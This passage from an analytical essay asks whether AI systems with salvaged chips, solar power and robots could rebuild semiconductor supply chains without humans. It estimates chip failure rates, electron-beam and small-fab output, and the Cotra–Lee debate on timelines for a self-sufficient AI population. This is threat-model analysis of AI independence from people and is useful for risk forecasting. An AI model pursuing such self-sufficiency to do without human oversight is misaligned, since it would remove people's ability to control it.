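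In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes asked a sceptical commenter to imagine that everyone on Earth died at once, leaving one such AI running on a solar-powered chip with two robots it could steer remotely. The robots would salvage chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, and students have built a $20,000 robot that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Byrnes conceded that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip supply chain, but saw nothing to stop it from taking that time.

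Byrnes also thinks the AI could get by with a much simpler supply chain than today's, because companies have chosen their methods for low cost rather than simplicity. Electron-beam writers, for example, draw finer lines than the best optical scanners and are far easier to build, but they are slow. An AI rebuilding from nothing might fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of them, which no company would do.

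Byrnes is probably right that a simpler industry is possible, since companies that compete on price have no reason to look for one. But electron beams simplify only the printing of patterns. Even a fab that prints slowly needs ion implantation, plasma etching, polishing and very pure materials to make a 28 nm chip.

### Power and worn-out robots

The commenter objected that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months, because human industry maintains everything they rely on. The commenter expected the electricity grid to fail within days and the AI to have no power after two weeks at most, but supported this timing only with two Reddit comments. The commenter also thought AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have little computing power and people have already used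 up the most accessible resources.

Byrnes replied that the scenario included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and the electronics already on the panel. The commenter, who had missed this detail, then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

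The numbers support Byrnes here. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) in January 2026. Servers and cooling roughly double that to about 20 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Solar panels that average a fifth of their peak output would need about 100 GW of peak capacity to supply that much, and the world already has more than 2,000 GW. The AI would also need batteries for the night, but it could start with far fewer chips. It might eventually make panels too. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build.

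Another commenter made the stronger objection that each robot built from scrap would probably be less precise and less reliable than its builder, and that the work would wear the builder out. Accuracy doesn't have to decline with every copy, since hand grinding can produce a lens more accurate than any tool in the workshop. But the robots would need to set up a proper machine shop before their own joints wore out.

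The commenter who conceded the point about power never withdrew the estimate of 300 years or more, and neither side worked out whether the chips would last that long.

### How long the salvaged chips would last

Data centres held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). Byrnes had guessed hundreds of millions. The 20 million figure comes from Epoch AI, which gives most of its chip counts a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction and doesn't subtract retired chips. Homes contain many more graphics chips, but most are much weaker.

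The best long-term evidence on failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyses more than 100,000 chip-years of use and finds that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. Goedecke reports in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the coolest group of chips survived three years, a loss of a little under 2% a year. After six years, survival within that group ranged from above 90% near the cold air inlet to just over 60% at the top, where losses averaged about 8% a year. This supports Byrnes's expectation that an AI with no way to replace its chips would keep them cool and clean.

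Newer chips may be less durable. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* describes a 54-day training run on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times, an annual rate of 9% of the chips. The share permanently lost was probably lower, because a chip that interrupts a run may work again after a restart or a repair.

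Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher failure rate, one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about 18% a year. This rate matches Meta's total of one interruption every three hours, but that total includes faults in cables and network switches, so the rate is too high for the chips alone.

Epoch AI elsewhere assumes that chips typically last three to six years, and a three-year life means losing about 30% of them a year. Goedecke traces the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" to an anonymous interviewee who was probably paid by the hour and so had an incentive to sound like an expert. Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a machine economy with no new chips would have no reason to retire working ones.

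If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, the number left after t years is

20 million × (1 − f)^t

| Lost each year | Basis | Lost in the first year | Left after 30 years | Time until a tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Titan's coolest chips | 400,000 | 11 million | 114 years |
| 9% | Meta's chip and memory faults | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 24 years |
| 30% | Three-year lifespan | 6 million | about 450 | 6.5 years |

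The 114 years is an upper limit, because Titan ran for less than seven years and failure rates normally rise once parts begin to wear out. At a failure rate of 9% a year, essentially no parts would be left after 300 years.

The AI could make its chips last longer by running only some of them at a time. If it ran a million and lost 9% of those a year, the other 19 million would replace the losses for about 200 years, provided they didn't deteriorate in storage. But a million chips may not be enough to rebuild an economy. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. If each chip did one person's job, as Byrnes's guess about computing needs implies, the AI would have to run all its chips at once.

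The starting date matters too. Epoch AI expects the stock to double about every nine months. At a 9% loss rate, the stock takes a little over seven years to halve, so every nine months that people keep building data centres would give the machines about seven more years.

### Replacing the losses with electron beams

Byrnes's warehouse of electron-beam machines would have to replace the chips that fail. Suppose each replacement has 8 cm² of silicon, about as much as an H100, divided into smaller dies. It uses a 28 nm process with 40 patterned layers, and the beam has to expose a quarter of the area in each layer. A beam of 1 nanoamp takes about 28 hours to expose a full square centimetre, or 7 hours for a quarter of one, so each chip takes

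8 cm² × 40 layers × 7 hours = 2,240 hours

If half the silicon works, one machine makes about two good chips a year. The next table assumes that the machines run continuously and each uses 5 kilowatts for its beam, pumps and electronics.

| Lost each year | Chips to replace | Single-beam machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1 GW |
| 9% | 1.8 million | 920,000 | 4.6 GW |
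| 30% | 6 million | 3.1 million | 15 GW |

At 10 m² each, 920,000 machines would cover about 9 km², so Byrnes is roughly right about the scale when he describes millions of machines in enormous warehouses.

However, this replaces the lost chips in number but not in computing power. Silicon made at 28 nm does roughly a tenth as much AI work per square centimetre as an H100. Replacing the lost computing at the 9% rate would take about 9 million machines and 46 GW, several times the power that all the chips use.

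Printing even one good replacement chip takes about 22 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 28 nm chip of the same size for 14 years. Most of the cost of slow machines is steel, electricity and labour, which an AI would also have to obtain, although Byrnes treats that cost as a concern for human businesses.

An AI would have better options than building the 920,000 machines. About 375 machines could do the same work at the rate reported for Mapper's machine, which has 65,000 beams. The AI could also write masks with electron beams and copy them with light. The website Live in the Future puts the price of a mask at $100,000 to $500,000, which is prohibitive for a prototype but trivial when spread over a million copies. Even if the masks were five times the size of the chip's pattern, six or seven single-beam machines could write a full set of 40 in a year. The fab would then need an excellent lens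 and, below about 350 nm, a laser. These parts are very difficult to make, but the AI would no longer need to build a million simpler machines.

Producing enough chips is a much smaller obstacle than getting any 28 nm process to work. Replacing 1.8 million chips a year would take about 3,400 300-mm wafers a month, around 3% of what TSMC's largest fabs process. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

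### Simple controllers and salvaged AI chips

A machine economy could start by making only the chips that control motors, furnaces and pumps, and use salvaged hardware for more demanding computing. Features of 5 to 10 µm would be enough for these control chips.

Making enough processors for a machine economy would still take more than a garage fab. At the yield of Motorola's 6800 in the mid-1970s, a three-inch wafer gave about 28 good processors. A million robot arms with six joints each and one processor per joint would need about 214,000 of those wafers, or nearly 600 a day for a year.

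The economy could then build more of any machine that repeats a fixed task, but not more of the AI that plans the work or the computers that let robots see, because both would still run on salvaged chips. If the number of machines grew by 20% a year while the number of AI chips fell by 9% a year, each remaining chip would have to serve 16 times as many machines after ten years. More efficient software might cover part of that at first, but eventually faults would occur faster than the AI could resolve them.

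Such an economy still fails Cotra's test, but it could last for decades and spend them building a better fab.

### Fabs that reach 130 to 28 nm

Once fabs can make chips that run AI, the stock no longer has to shrink to nothing. It settles where failures equal production:

stock = chips made per year / share lost per year

Under the same assumptions as before, a 28 nm line that processes 1,000 wafers of 300 mm a month would make about 530,000 good chips a year. If 9% of chips were lost each year, the line could sustain 5.9 million of them, with the computing power of roughly 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of the world's AI chips in January 2026 at over 15 million H100s. Ten such lines could sustain more than a quarter of that.

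The AI population could then grow as fast as the economy added fabs. No supply has to run out, provided the machines can make everything a 28 nm fab uses, including its implanters, lenses, resists and spare parts. No small fab has come close to making all of these itself. The economy would also be unable to train the largest models for a long time, because each would take tens of millions of 28 nm chips to train.

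Equipment for 130 nm is easier to make, but it would leave much less computing to spare. The object-recognition chip made at that size did about a seventieth as much work per square centimetre as Google's 28 nm TPU. By that measure, the same line would sustain the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s. That might be enough to keep the economy running while it worked towards 28 nm, and a machine economy that also had salvaged chips could start at 130 nm.

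### Fabs that stay at 1 to 10 µm

If the fabs never made features smaller than 10 µm, the economy would lose its AI when the last salvaged chips failed. The motor controllers would keep working, but nothing could diagnose a new fault or change a plan, so the machinery would run until it broke in a way nobody had anticipated.

At 1 µm the outcome is less clear. A machine that runs a 10-billion-parameter model at five tokens a second needs about 38,000 memory chips of 1 megabit. These chips are typically 0.5 cm² each, so at a 50% yield they take 38,000 cm² of silicon to make. The line that made 530,000 chips a year at 28 nm could build about 220 of these machines a year. If each memory chip lasted 10 million hours on average, a machine would need only about 33 replacements a year. Over a few decades, the economy could accumulate thousands of slow AIs.

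Robots would be the harder part. A general-purpose controller with a billion weights, running 50 times a second, would need about 125 chips like ANNA, the Bell Laboratories neural-network chip, and 3,800 memory chips. Reading the weights alone would take about 2.4 kilowatts. Each robot would need its own computer, which would have to stand beside it or control it by radio. A few thousand such robots seem possible in theory, but they would have to do work that Cotra's estimate implies would need tens of millions of people. They would also have to maintain implanters and plasma etchers, which even a 1 µm fab needs.

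### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee give very different estimates of when AI could manage all this. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In their conversation, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, durable robots. Lee bases this on reporting about robots, including a visit to Starship six years before the conversation. Starship's delivery robots already worked well then and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon, probably because of repairs and thin profits rather than a missing invention. Cotra thinks robots lack good control more than good bodies. If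 so, better AI could quite suddenly make humanoids already in production useful.

Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and people to do the rest. The remaining work is spread across the world, so if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. *One does not simply replace the humans* similarly argues that an AI that wanted to do without people would have to take over every stage from silicon mining to final assembly.

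A simple chip industry would help with this, because it needs fewer materials from fewer places. Its tools could also suit clumsy robots. Lee suggests that machines with bigger knobs might make up for robots' poor dexterity. Minimal Fab already keeps its wafers in sealed containers, so a robot would only have to carry a container from one tool to the next.

They disagree most about unwritten knowledge. Lee guesses that restarting the world's fabs without their staff might take decades. After 30 years, the machines would still have 11 million chips at the lowest of the failure rates above, 1.2 million at the middle one and almost none at the highest. Unless modern chips last only about three years, the AI could probably survive that long, though with far fewer workers by the end.

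Cotra expects AI companies to prevent most of the delay by training AI on fab work. Lee doubts that this would pay, because the routine work in a fab is probably automated already and people are there mainly to fix machines. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps open new fabs is valuable. Lee accepts that companies will try it. There appears to be no public example yet of an AI system running a chip process from start to finish.

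This incentive applies only to modern fabs. No company will make money by teaching AI to run a 10 µm PMOS line, so an AI that fell back on simple chipmaking would have to learn it mostly from documents.

### Learning to make chips from documents

Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* quotes Andy Grove, a former head of Intel, as saying in 2010 that moving factories abroad had broken a "chain of experience". That chain has also broken for the processes of the 1970s, since most of the engineers who ran them have retired or died. The small fabs are therefore a partial test of whether someone can recover a lost process from what those engineers wrote down.

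Results at 10 µm are encouraging. Zeloof got a four-mask process working in a garage while still at school, and a JAXA circuit designer with no training in chipmaking made a CMOS chip by following stored recipes. Mistakes also waste little time at this scale. A full run takes Zeloof about 12 hours, so a fab running around the clock could try two versions a day, while a wafer on an advanced process spends about three months in the fab. An AI that learns by trial and error would get nearly 200 times as many attempts from each line.

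But none of these people worked from documents alone. Zeloof's second process started from factory-coated wafers, the Hacker Fab's students work among people who have made transistors before, and AIST's engineers had built and tuned the tools the JAXA designer used.

Written records can also be wrong, as the furnace temperature in the Berkeley students' log probably is. An AI could catch that mistake with the Deal–Grove equation, but it could not fix a contaminated furnace tube or a worn valve by calculation.

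There is hardly any evidence about simple fabs working below 1 µm. Nobody has rebuilt a 130 nm process from published papers, and the settings that make one work are mostly trade secrets. Some of those settings would survive on the fabs' computers and would give an AI a better start than a textbook, as long as it could get the same machines running again.

Testing Lee's objection at 10 µm would be cheap by the standards of AI research. Someone could give an AI system a set of robot arms, a laboratory like the early Hacker Fab, which cost $70,000, and every published process record, without letting it consult experts. The time it took to produce a working chip would be better evidence about the objection than any of the projects so far, because people did the work in all of them.
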